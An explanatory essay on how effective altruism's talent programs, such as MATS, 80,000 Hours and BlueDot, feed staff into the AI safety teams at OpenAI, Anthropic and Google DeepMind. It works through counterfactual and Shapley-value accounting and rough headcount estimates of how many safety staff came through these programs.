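# Effective altruism's talent programs and the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

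## What are the talent programs, and what is being claimed for them?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most, and then act on the answer. It took shape around 2010, much of it at Oxford, and much of its early advice was about which charities to give to. Effective altruists tend to rank problems by how much is at stake, how far extra effort would help, and how few people already work on them. This led part of the movement to artificial intelligence, because very few people were working on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, puts the number working full time on that risk at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it announced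 that it would put its new effort there and publish little on anything else. One commenter under the announcement objected, and wanted the AI work spun off under another name so that people drawn to other causes would still have a way in.

A field of a few dozen people cannot grow through ordinary academic training because it has too few teachers. So EA donors paid for recruitment directly, through talent programs, which are organised efforts to bring people into AI safety. Some participants now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

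### What the programs do

80,000 Hours takes its name from the rough length of a working life. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board, and headhunts for some vacancies. It also offers advising calls, in which an adviser talks through someone's options and makes introductions. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had a call in his second year at Cambridge, when he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". His account is one of a dozen or so in Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker. He says the call led him to stop waiting to be certain before he tried anything, and to get in touch with people doing experimental safety work at the labs, some of whom he already knew but had never written to.

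MATS is a much bigger commitment. Stanford students started it as a part-time project in 2021, and it is now a full-time research fellowship of about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing time for technical projects. Each fellow works on a research project with an established mentor, often a lab employee, and a research manager who helps keep the project on track. Selection takes several rounds, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists interviews, work tests, coding assessments and writing samples, depending on the mentor. Afterwards fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. A fellow therefore leaves with some research to show employers and a mentor who has watched them work for three months, can give them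 a reference, and may work at the company they hope to join.

Introductory courses come much earlier in the process. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, teaches AI safety mostly online and helps its students look for jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 with a staff of seven.

University groups work less formally. Before Harvard had a formal AI safety group, Gabriel Wu joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He went on to a long workshop, an interpretability bootcamp and an internship, later ran the Harvard AI Safety Team, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. In his account to Bergal, he stresses that older students picked him out and pushed him to apply for things. 80,000 Hours warns that such groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

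Conferences and retreats let newcomers meet people who already do the work. Some are EA events, such as the EA Global series, and others focus only on AI, such as the alignment workshops run by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Bergal speculates that meeting people at the same career stage makes a career change feel realistic to someone who had only read about the subject online.

Career grants pay for people's time. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, did his first safety research alongside his PhD with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. He already wanted to do the work, but the grant removed his worries about money and a stable career. He also took it as a sign that somebody thought he was good enough to take a chance on.

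### Who pays

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its capacity-building team has 11 people, about a third of the staff who work on its AI grants. Bergal, who works on the team, says it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She names MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours among its largest grantees, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and many university groups.

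Dividing that sum by the number of graduates at the three labs would not give a price per hire, because the same budget supports Tarbell, which trains journalists, and much other work that never leads to a lab. The largest funder also does not always think staffing the labs is the best outcome. Bergal argues that many of the people whom Anthropic's safety teams and several nonprofits are now hiring at the margin would do more good by starting or joining talent programs.

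Benefiting from EA money is also weak evidence of a person's beliefs. In its call for the 2027 cohort, MATS asks for strong reasoning and research potential, welcomes policy people with backgrounds in national security or cybersecurity, and does not mention effective altruism. Bergal thinks that many more people reached AI safety through EA before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often come to the subject directly. A fellow can spend three months on an EA-funded stipend without calling themselves an effective altruist, and some would dislike the label.

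### What safety staff do at the three labs

Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as its developers intend, and to find out when it does not. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Evaluation staff test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon, so the company can decide on safeguards.

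Anthropic divides the work in much the same way. It lists an Alignment team, an Interpretability team and a Frontier Red Team, which examines what the models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operation. It also has a Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI in practice, and a group of economists. Whether those two count as safety teams depends on how broadly the term is defined. The Alignment team is also a mixed case because, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, it both tests models for bad behaviour and develops the character of Claude, the assistant that the company sells.

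OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its teams. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company put safety and research under a single vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the merger as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. According to the update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now lead the work on cyber and biological risk. OpenAI says there is also a lead for AI self-improvement, and that all of these leads report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

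Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment group described itself in 2024 as the company's main safety group. It did alignment research, including interpretability, and its frontier safety side tested for dangerous capabilities.

Safety staff are also hard to count because people move in and out of safety work. By 8 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, citing a breach of trust. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believes he was fired for raising safety concerns, but OpenAI denies any such link. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving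 more than 100 others. An engineer who moved from pretraining to building monitoring tools is doing safety work by any ordinary description, though a talent program may have had no part in the move.

Some of the people who evaluate a lab's models work for other organisations. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would act as "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the assessors' access is narrow. One of the four organisations is Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's company, which he developed out of his MATS fellowship. A count of OpenAI employees would leave out this route from MATS into the lab's safety work.

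### What "came through" can mean

People in the field often say that a colleague "came through" 80,000 Hours or MATS. The weakest connection this may describe is having once read an article or listened to the podcast, which takes an hour and usually leaves no record. An advising call is a stronger connection, because it is a conversation about the person's own choices and may lead to introductions. A course or a student group takes up some evenings over weeks or years. A grant pays for months of work. A completed fellowship is the strongest connection, with three months of full-time research and often another half-year or more on the extension. In surveys, far more staff will report having "engaged with" 80,000 Hours than having had a call, so anyone quoting a share for a team needs to specify the type of contact it counts.

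These grades measure how much of a program someone received, which is a poor guide to how much it changed their career. MATS is highly selective, and people who pass several rounds of tests to spend three months on alignment research have often already settled on the subject. Nanda's call took a tiny fraction of that time and came when he was leaning towards finance. Some calls may well have changed a career more than some fellowships did, but we can't tell from attendance lists.

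Some people also had contact with more than one program. Hobbhahn received both a grant and a fellowship. Nanda took part in a summer camp and a student group and had an advising call, so three organisations could truthfully list him as an alumnus. Adding up the programs' shares would count such people more than once.

### Four claims

The general case for the programs is called the multiplier argument. Suppose someone can either do some safety work or spend the same time persuading an equally able friend to make a career of it. Persuading the friend yields a whole extra career. As Bergal says, the argument depends on how good the first person's own work would have been and how easily people can be persuaded.

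80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety jobs, and 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 careers. Although the 1,000 is a count of people, the 10% is an assumption that 80,000 Hours presents as modest, and the result scales directly with it. At 1%, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers, and at 50%, several hundred.

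Arguments about the labs similarly mix up a count with an effect. They involve four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Passage: the person took part in a program. In 2025 MATS reported more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that ran from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. That is a claim about passage, and it gives no separate figure for the labs.
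- Career change: without the program, the person would have done something else. Bergal argues for this when she writes that deliberate efforts make a big difference to individual careers.
- Unfilled job: without this person, the post would have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours comes close to saying so of AI safety employers in general, who in its view often find a wide gap between their best and second-best candidates and sometimes struggle to hire anyone.
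- Existence of the team: without the movement, the lab would have had no such group. Hobbhahn says something of this kind about Apollo, which in his words "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". For the labs it is a question about founders and early history, some of it older than MATS or BlueDot.

An invented case shows how much these claims can differ. Lena is in the fourth year of a doctorate in machine learning. She has published two papers on interpretability and has a list of labs to apply to. She sees that a researcher she admires is taking MATS fellows, applies, and spends a productive 12 weeks in Berkeley. The following spring, a lab's interpretability team hires her. MATS can rightly list her among its alumni, and it is true that she went through the program before joining the lab.

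But in this story Lena was going to apply to that team anyway, so the fellowship did not change her career and at most brought her application forward by a few months. The lab would have filled the job without her, because it had a second candidate, nearly as good, who had never heard of 80,000 Hours and would have accepted the same week. The team's founders were neural-network researchers with no tie to effective altruism, who set it up because they wanted to know how their models worked.

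Changing one detail of the example can change one answer without changing the others. If Lena had been about to accept an offer from a trading firm when MATS took her, the program did change her career, but the second candidate would still have filled the post without her. If an EA donor had paid for the team's first two years, the team might not exist without the movement, even though Lena and everyone else now on it would have become interpretability researchers anyway.

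## How would one calculate a program's effect on a safety team?

One can stipulate the answers for an invented person such as Lena. Nobody knows them for each of a hundred real graduates, so the calculation has to use probabilities.

Take a program with N graduates in safety jobs at a lab. Let c be the chance that a graduate would not have entered AI safety without the program, and let r be the chance that the lab would have filled the job with someone else. A graduate makes the team bigger only if the program brought them in and the job would otherwise have stayed empty, which gives

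extra staff = N × c × (1 − r).

As an example with made-up values, suppose N is 100. If c = 0.4 and r = 0.7, the program brought 40 people into the field, the lab would have replaced 28 of them, and the team is 12 people larger than it would have been without the program. If c = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the program brought in 80, the lab would have replaced 16, and the team is 64 people larger. The program's alumni list would contain the same 100 names in both cases.

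### What c and r depend on

One can estimate c by asking graduates what they would have done otherwise, but they may imagine the wrong alternative. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the EA Forum, warns against assuming that if one organisation hadn't acted, all the others would have done exactly what they did. In one of its examples, a charity spends $1 million on bednets, but the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them if the charity had stayed out. The charity's effect is then $500,000 of extra nets, plus whatever good the department did with its money instead. Similarly, if MATS had never existed, its donors might have paid for another fellowship that admitted many of the same people. Graduates who sincerely say that MATS changed their careers can't know whether that would have happened.

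The value of r depends on how a lab decides how many people to hire. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* covers how many extra jobs are created when one more person offers to work in a field. This number is between zero and one and corresponds to 1 − r. In the textbook model, the newcomer lowers wages slightly, employers hire a little more, and some other workers leave for other fields. If employers and workers are equally sensitive to the wage, the result is half a job. The result is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical schools. It is close to one under "threshold hiring", where an employer takes anyone who meets a high standard and few people do. The article suggests that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, hired roughly in this way. A lab with a budget for twenty interpretability researchers and a long queue of good applicants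 resembles the medical schools. The same lab may be more like GiveWell when it wants someone to lead a new line of research.

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes wrote as though r were close to 1 in general, so that a worker's direct contribution came to almost nothing. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* withdrew that view and apologised for it, partly because it may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations. Replaceability makes a worker's true effect smaller than it looks, but we can't work out from that alone how much smaller, and a large effect could be halved and still be large. The article suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

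Even accurate averages for c and r can give the wrong answer, because the program's effect depends on the replaceability of the people it actually brought in. Suppose 50 of the 100 graduates have c = 0.8 and the other 50 would have come anyway (c = 0), so the average c is 0.4. If r is 0.9 for the first 50 and 0.5 for the rest, the average r is 0.7 and the formula gives 12 extra staff. The true number is 50 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 4. If the two values of r are swapped, the formula still gives 12, but the true number is 20.

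The value of r should be lower for MATS as a whole than for any one of its graduates. If a lab couldn't have hired a particular MATS fellow, it might have hired the runner-up, who might also be a MATS fellow. Without MATS, dozens of people would be missing at once, including some of the runners-up. A hiring manager could therefore truthfully say that a substitute was available for each of forty hires, even if there weren't enough substitutes to replace all forty.

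### Better hires

A program can also improve a team without making it larger, if the graduate is better than the person the lab would otherwise have hired. Let q be that gain, as a fraction of one researcher's work. The program then adds a further N × c × r × q.

With q = 0.2, this comes to 5.6 researchers in the first case and 3.2 in the second, for totals of 17.6 and 67.2. With q = 0.5, it comes to 14 and 8, for totals of 26 and 72. When replacement is easy, the gain from better hires can exceed the gain from extra ones, which happens at r = 0.7 if q is above about 0.43. A higher q also makes r matter less, so the second total is more than five times the first when q is 0 but less than three times when q is 0.5.

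In principle, q can be negative if a lab picks the graduate over a candidate who would have done better. Labs try hard to avoid this, but a MATS fellow whose mentor works at the lab has an advantage over an equally good stranger, and part of that advantage may have nothing to do with ability.

### People who would have come later

Some graduates would have entered AI safety anyway, only later. For them, the program's effect needs a separate calculation that counts only the years gained. If 100 people each enter two years early, the field gains 200 researcher-years rather than 100 careers.

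The difference between adding new researchers and helping people start sooner depends on how long a career lasts. A rough estimate in the discussion under *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp Arb Research*, an evaluation of another talent program, assumes that a new researcher contributes ten years of work after adjustments for quality and for when the work happens. On that assumption, 100 new careers are worth 1,000 researcher-years, while starting 100 careers two years sooner is worth 200, the equivalent of 20 new careers. The estimate also assumes that each new researcher costs $30,000, so a million dollars would buy about 333 researcher-years. If the program only brought each person forward by two years, the same million would buy about 67.

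If AI systems take over most of this research in five years, a career that starts now counts for at most five years, and arriving two years early is worth 40% of it, compared with 20% of a ten-year career. Someone who expects advanced AI soon should therefore place a higher value on programs that only help people start sooner.

Replacement reduces this figure as well, because the lab might have hired someone else for those two years. With r = 0.7, the 200 researcher-years shrink to 60.

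A speed-up is easy to mistake for a change of career. If a program lets one person start two years early and diverts another from finance, both can truthfully say during their first two years on the job that they wouldn't be there without it. Suppose the program led 40 of the 100 graduates to change career, brought in another 40 two years early, and made no difference to the other 20. With r = 0.7 and ten-year careers, the career changers add 120 researcher-years and the early starters add 24, for a total of 144. Treating all 80 as career changers would give 240.

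### One lab and the whole field

If a lab can't hire a MATS graduate and instead recruits someone from a safety nonprofit, the lab's team is no smaller, but the nonprofit has a vacancy. If the nonprofit fills it with a physicist who would otherwise have left research, the field is no smaller either. If it can't find anyone, the field is one researcher short, and that loss does not appear in the lab's headcount.

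80,000 Hours points out that when you take a job, the person who would have had it becomes free to work elsewhere. Let f be the chance that this person goes on to fill a safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. The field then gains N × c × (1 − r + r × f) people. If f is zero, the results are 12 and 64, the same as for the lab. If f is 1, they rise to 40 and 80, and r no longer affects them. So someone who thinks that good safety researchers are scarce everywhere can accept that labs replace people easily and still believe that the programs enlarge the field a great deal.

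If the field has a fixed number of posts and more applicants than posts, an extra graduate displaces the weakest person who would otherwise have had a job somewhere in it. The gain is the difference between those two people, which can be much larger than the q one lab would find by comparing its first and second choices.

A program can also help a lab without helping the field. Suppose a fellowship persuades a university researcher who already works on alignment to move to Google DeepMind. Under the definition above, c is zero because this person was already in AI safety, but the lab has gained a researcher from the university. To calculate the effect on one lab, we have to define c as the chance that the graduate would not have joined that lab without the program. Conversely, Hobbhahn's work at Apollo adds an organisation to the field but nobody to a lab's payroll.

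### Adding up several programs

All of this assumes a single program, but many researchers have been through two or three. Suppose a fictional researcher, Tomas, first heard about alignment in a student group and later did a fellowship. Without the group he would never have applied to the fellowship, and without the fellowship no lab would have hired him. The group and the fellowship then each have a counterfactual effect of one researcher. If both report this to a donor who adds up the effects, the donor will count Tomas twice.

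Now suppose that either the group or the fellowship would have been enough to get him into the field. Removing only one would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, and the two effects sum to zero. Yet if both were removed, he would be working in a bank.

In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) raised the problem of effective altruism organisations overcounting their impact. He compared them to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups used different methods to estimate deaths from different diseases and sometimes counted the same death two or three times.

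One proposed remedy is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. A cause's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the causes are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If Tomas needed both programs, the first program added contributes nothing and the second contributes one researcher. Each program is second in one of the two orders, so each is credited with half a researcher. If either program would have sufficed, the first contributes the researcher and the second contributes nothing, so each is again credited with half.

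| What Tomas needed | Counterfactual effect of the group | Counterfactual effect of the fellowship | Sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ and ½ |
| Either program | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Only the fellowship | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Real cases will be less tidy. Suppose Tomas had no chance of becoming a safety researcher without either program, a 20% chance with the group alone, 50% with the fellowship alone, and 90% with both. The group's counterfactual effect is 0.4 (the fall from 90% to 50% without it) and the fellowship's is 0.7 (the fall from 90% to 20%), for a total of 1.1. A program's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other program. That is 0.3 for the group (the average of 0.2 and 0.4) and 0.6 for the fellowship (the average of 0.5 and 0.7). These add up to 0.9, the programs' combined effect.

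### Shapley values or counterfactuals?

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued that effective altruists should stop trying to maximise their counterfactual impact and maximise their Shapley value instead. In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 in the joint project, because it fails without either of them, and 10 in a separate project. Donors who maximise counterfactual impact will therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximise Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

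*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* had already defended the ordinary measure. If three organisations were each necessary for a result, the effect of each was the whole result. But adding the three effects together is a mistake, because each is measured against a different imagined world, with a different organisation missing. Their combined effect has to be measured against a world without any of them, and it equals the result counted once. On this view the two donors face no paradox either, since a donor who can persuade the other to split up makes a counterfactual difference of 5 units by doing so.

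A comment under the post argues against dividing credit. In its example, a project worth $1 billion needs one last contribution, which would cost you $2. If you count only a billionth of the result as yours, your share is $1, so you keep your $2 and the world loses $1 billion. Another commenter thought that a proper Shapley calculation would avoid this by subtracting what everyone else could have done with their resources. This may work while the others are still deciding, but it won't help if they have already spent the money.

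The philosopher Toby Ord made this point about Sempere's own example in a comment reprinted in *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020). If the other donor has already paid $1,000 into the joint project, your money will produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, but simply comparing Shapley values would lead you to choose the worse option. Ord suggested treating others' existing commitments as fixed and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open. Sempere replied that this lets other people exploit you, because anyone who commits early to a pet cause can get you to fund it too. He traced the disagreement to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Ord's advice seems right to me for a grant that is truly settled, but large donors in a small field watch one another, and fewer of their decisions may be settled than they appear.

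Shapley values also depend on who is counted as a participant, and there is no neutral way to decide that. If Tomas and the lab that hired him are also counted as necessary, the student group's share falls from a half to a quarter, though it did nothing different. In his second post, Sempere concedes that organisations can raise their joint share by splitting up. If the fellowship turned its funded extension into a separate body, and Tomas needed the group, the fellowship and the extension, each would get a third. The fellowship and the extension would then hold two thirds together, where the fellowship alone had held a half. Effort doesn't affect the shares. A student group that only forwarded the fellowship's advertisement gets the same half as one that taught Tomas for two years, provided he would never have applied without it. Sempere concludes that no rule has every property one would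 like, and says his enthusiasm has cooled somewhat.

Other writers were less cautious. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later forum post, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a Substack essay, treats dividing a result among the people who produced it as an elementary error.

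One of Sempere's examples concerns hiring, where r matters again. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and several equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual effect is zero, because another could take the post. With two applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is about 67 and each applicant's is about 17. With three, the values are 75 and about 8. (For seven applicants Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the values for six; the correct values are 87.5 and 1.79.) The more easily an employer can replace people, the more credit goes to whoever created the job. For a safety team, that means the lab's founders and managers, and perhaps whoever persuaded them to have such a team.

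People often use these measures to answer different questions. A donor deciding whether to fund next year's fellowship should use its counterfactual effect, given what the other programs and donors would do in response. Donors who want to share the costs of a success fairly, or reward the organisations behind it, have a reason to use Shapley values. The simplest way to calculate what all the talent programs together did for a safety team is to treat them as one actor and imagine removing them all at once. Tomas then counts as one researcher, whether he needed both programs or either would have been enough.

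This also affects how to read graduates' own answers. If either program would have been enough, Tomas can truthfully tell the fellowship that he would have got into the field without it, and tell the student group the same. Each program's survey would then record a c of zero for him, even though he would not have entered the field without at least one of them.

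## How many safety staff at the three labs came through these programs?

Nobody appears to have published this number for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A rough calculation from public figures suggests that MATS alumni made up between a seventh and a third of the three labs' combined safety staff in early 2026. This estimate counts safety staff broadly, including people who work on security and users' mental health. Among alignment and interpretability researchers alone, the share could be about half.

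The share of safety staff who had contact with any talent program, including a course or an advising call, must be at least as high as the share who went through MATS, but public counts don't show how much higher it is.

### What MATS counts

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part since late 2021 by September 2026, and 75% of alumni were working in alignment, transparency or security. Applied to all 631, that would be about 470 people. The true number is probably a little lower, because some finished so recently that they may not have a job yet. MATS names 24 organisations that have hired its alumni, from Anthropic to small nonprofits, but doesn't say how many each one hired.

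The closest thing to a breakdown is MATS's 2025 figure of more than 200 alumni at the three labs, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, the independent research groups Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, "and more". The number at the three labs must therefore be well below 200.

At least five MATS alumni have accepted jobs at Anthropic. MATS publishes testimonials from 13 alumni, three of whom work at Anthropic: Nina Panickssery, Johannes Treutlein and Dan Valentine. None of the 13 lists OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. Alex Turner, a MATS mentor who writes as turntrout, names two more former fellows who accepted jobs at Anthropic, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler. MATS chose its testimonials to attract applicants and Turner was listing his successes, so five is only a minimum and can't be used to estimate the total.

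Treutlein's case also shows why counting only fellows' first jobs would give too low a number. He did MATS in the summer of 2022, then began a doctorate at Berkeley, and joined Anthropic in 2024, so a list of where the 2022 fellows went next would count him as a student.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, but the results can't be used to work out how many of the labs' safety staff came through the program. Only 123 people replied, and MATS's table of their answers puts 100% of one cohort under "frontier lab", which can't be the share with jobs at the labs.

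### Clay's dataset

Christopher Clay's dataset for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* could come much closer to an answer. He went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs that he thought could lead straight to a job. MATS is the largest, with 218 profiles. Another 213 are from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which lean towards governance and policy, and the journalism program Tarbell, so few of those fellows would be candidates for an interpretability team.

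Clay wanted to know who stayed in AI safety and how people moved between fellowships. He used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged for himself, without a formal definition, whether each person's job counted as AI safety. He warns that the results are indicative rather than precise.

One reader of the post asked how many fellows work at frontier labs, at which labs, and in which roles. Clay could give only a rough figure for those in lab jobs outside the safety teams, about 30 people or 4.5%. He says the data could show which fellowships lead to jobs at which labs, and describes the work as quite straightforward. He shares the raw data only on request because it contains personal information.

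Any count from this dataset would need scaling up, because Clay's 218 MATS profiles cover only about half of the program's 446 alumni as of around the start of 2026. If he found 20 MATS alumni on a lab's safety team, the real number might be nearer 40, provided the missing half went to similar places. They may not have, since people who are proud of their jobs may be easier to find online. The data on smaller fellowships has gaps too. Clay has only 12 profiles for IAPS, and four of those people did another fellowship, yet he records nine moves between IAPS and GovAI, so some IAPS fellows must appear only under GovAI.

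### How many safety staff there are

The labs declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson how many people they employ on safety. For her March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), the London business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 made up about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

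Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly. Its definition included people who align models with human values, keep systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

All three labs said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figures. Anthropic argued that all its key teams do safety work and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This is hard to assess without a figure from Anthropic, but its alignment team also develops its product's character, so some people could always be counted as either safety or product staff.

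*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates the size of every organisation in the field, gives a much narrower count. It lists 40 full-time technical safety research staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85. It adds ten governance staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. The count includes only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, so it leaves out engineers who work on safety part time.

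Several readers thought these numbers were too small. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another inferred from the author's upward revisions to past years' totals that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The author replied that part of the revision came from a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. That assumption would inflate the totals for early years but not for 2025, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem. But the author accepted that the labs had grown quickly and that the figures for them might be too low.

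The two estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of three, partly because they use different definitions and probably partly because of growth in the months between them. The gap is wider for OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, where the estimates are 45 and about 250.

### A rough estimate for MATS

The share of safety staff who came through MATS is the number of MATS alumni on the labs' safety teams divided by the size of those teams. To estimate the number of alumni, one has to start with the 200 or more who work at the employers MATS lists and guess how many of them are at the labs.

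One way to estimate the number is to assume that alumni are spread across the named employers in proportion to size. The field survey gives a total of 195 technical staff for seven of the eight (RAND is missing): 85 at the three labs, 50 at the AI Security Institute, 31 at METR, 19 at Apollo and 10 at Redwood. The labs' share is 43.6%, and the same share of 200 is 87 people.

That could easily be wrong. MATS's "and more" means that some of the 200 work for employers it did not name. Those people, and any alumni at RAND, would lower the figure. But many MATS mentors work at the labs, and fellows may follow them there, which would raise it. A guess of 25% to 60%, or 50 to 120 people, allows for both possibilities.

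The denominator can be Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff, minus those at xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of Olson's column, mentions reports of two or three safety staff at xAI, which leaves about 370 for the three labs. The table again divides the alumni between the labs using the survey's proportions, which give Anthropic 40 out of every 85.

| | Low | Middle | High |
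|---|---|---|---|
| Part of MATS's 200 at the three labs (assumed) | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| MATS alumni at the three labs | 50 | 87 | 120 |
| Share of safety staff, three labs together (370) | 14% | 24% | 32% |
| Share at Anthropic (119) | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Share at OpenAI and Google DeepMind together (251) | 11% | 18% | 25% |

The high column is hard to believe. It leaves only 80 alumni for the other five named organisations and every unnamed one, although the AI Security Institute alone is larger than any single lab's team in the survey. The middle column may also be somewhat high, because it counts every alumnus at a lab as a member of a safety team, and Clay's rough figure for other lab jobs shows that some are not. If the labs are right that Glass.ai missed people, the shares would also be lower. With 50% more staff, for example, the middle estimates would fall to 16% for the three labs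 and 23% for Anthropic. But the estimates could also be too low, because MATS said "200+" and more fellows had graduated by March 2026.

About a fifth of the safety staff at the three labs together, and about a quarter of those at Anthropic, seem to have come through these programs. The five alumni named earlier would be only 4% of Anthropic's 119, so most of the Anthropic estimate is inferred.

The figures don't support a separate range for OpenAI or for Google DeepMind. Mentat's summary gives OpenAI roughly 200 safety staff, which would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind, but it gives no source for the 200. The method in the middle column puts 31 MATS alumni at Google DeepMind, which would be about three quarters of a team of 40 or well over half of a team of 50. If OpenAI's team were small and Google DeepMind had most of the 251, the share would be closer to an eighth. OpenAI's total is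 equally hard to determine because of its reorganisations.

Dividing the same 87 alumni by the survey's 85 technical staff gives an impossible share of more than 100%. MATS's 200 alumni would also outnumber all 195 technical staff at the seven employers. Either many of the 200 work elsewhere or in jobs the survey leaves out, or the survey's headcounts are too low. If the labs' technical teams were twice as large, the 87 alumni would make up 51% of them.

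The share may be much higher under a narrow definition of safety staff than under a broad one. MATS fellows mostly train for technical research, so they are probably more common on alignment and interpretability teams than among security engineers or people who handle distressed users. Half of a lab's alignment team could have come through MATS even if only a fifth of its safety staff did.

### Why the programs' totals can't be added

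Adding this share to the shares for the other programs would give too high a total, because many people have been through more than one.

In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was looking at and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. The 647 fellows had taken at least 799 fellowship places, so adding up the fellowships' own lists would overcount the fellows by at least 23%.

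The overlap with other fellowships was 32% for Talos, 30% for ERA, 21% for MATS and 5% for Tarbell. Fellows who did MATS and another fellowship tended to do MATS later. Of its 218 fellows, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. Thirteen MATS fellows had links with SPAR, a part-time program that pairs newcomers with research mentors; nine with AI Safety Camp; and seven with ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Each of these programs can truthfully claim some of the same people as MATS.

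Clay looked only at fellowships. The overlap must be much larger once courses, student groups and advising calls are included, because people usually hear about fellowships through them. Nearly 1,000 people from BlueDot now hold full-time AI safety jobs, which gives some idea of the scale. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, so BlueDot alone would account for nine in ten. MATS's 470 or so would add another 43%, bringing the total to well over 100% before any other program is counted.

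Some of that excess is people who did both programs. The field has also grown since 2025. But BlueDot and MATS probably count jobs as AI safety that the survey does not. If so, their totals can't be compared with its headcounts for the labs either.

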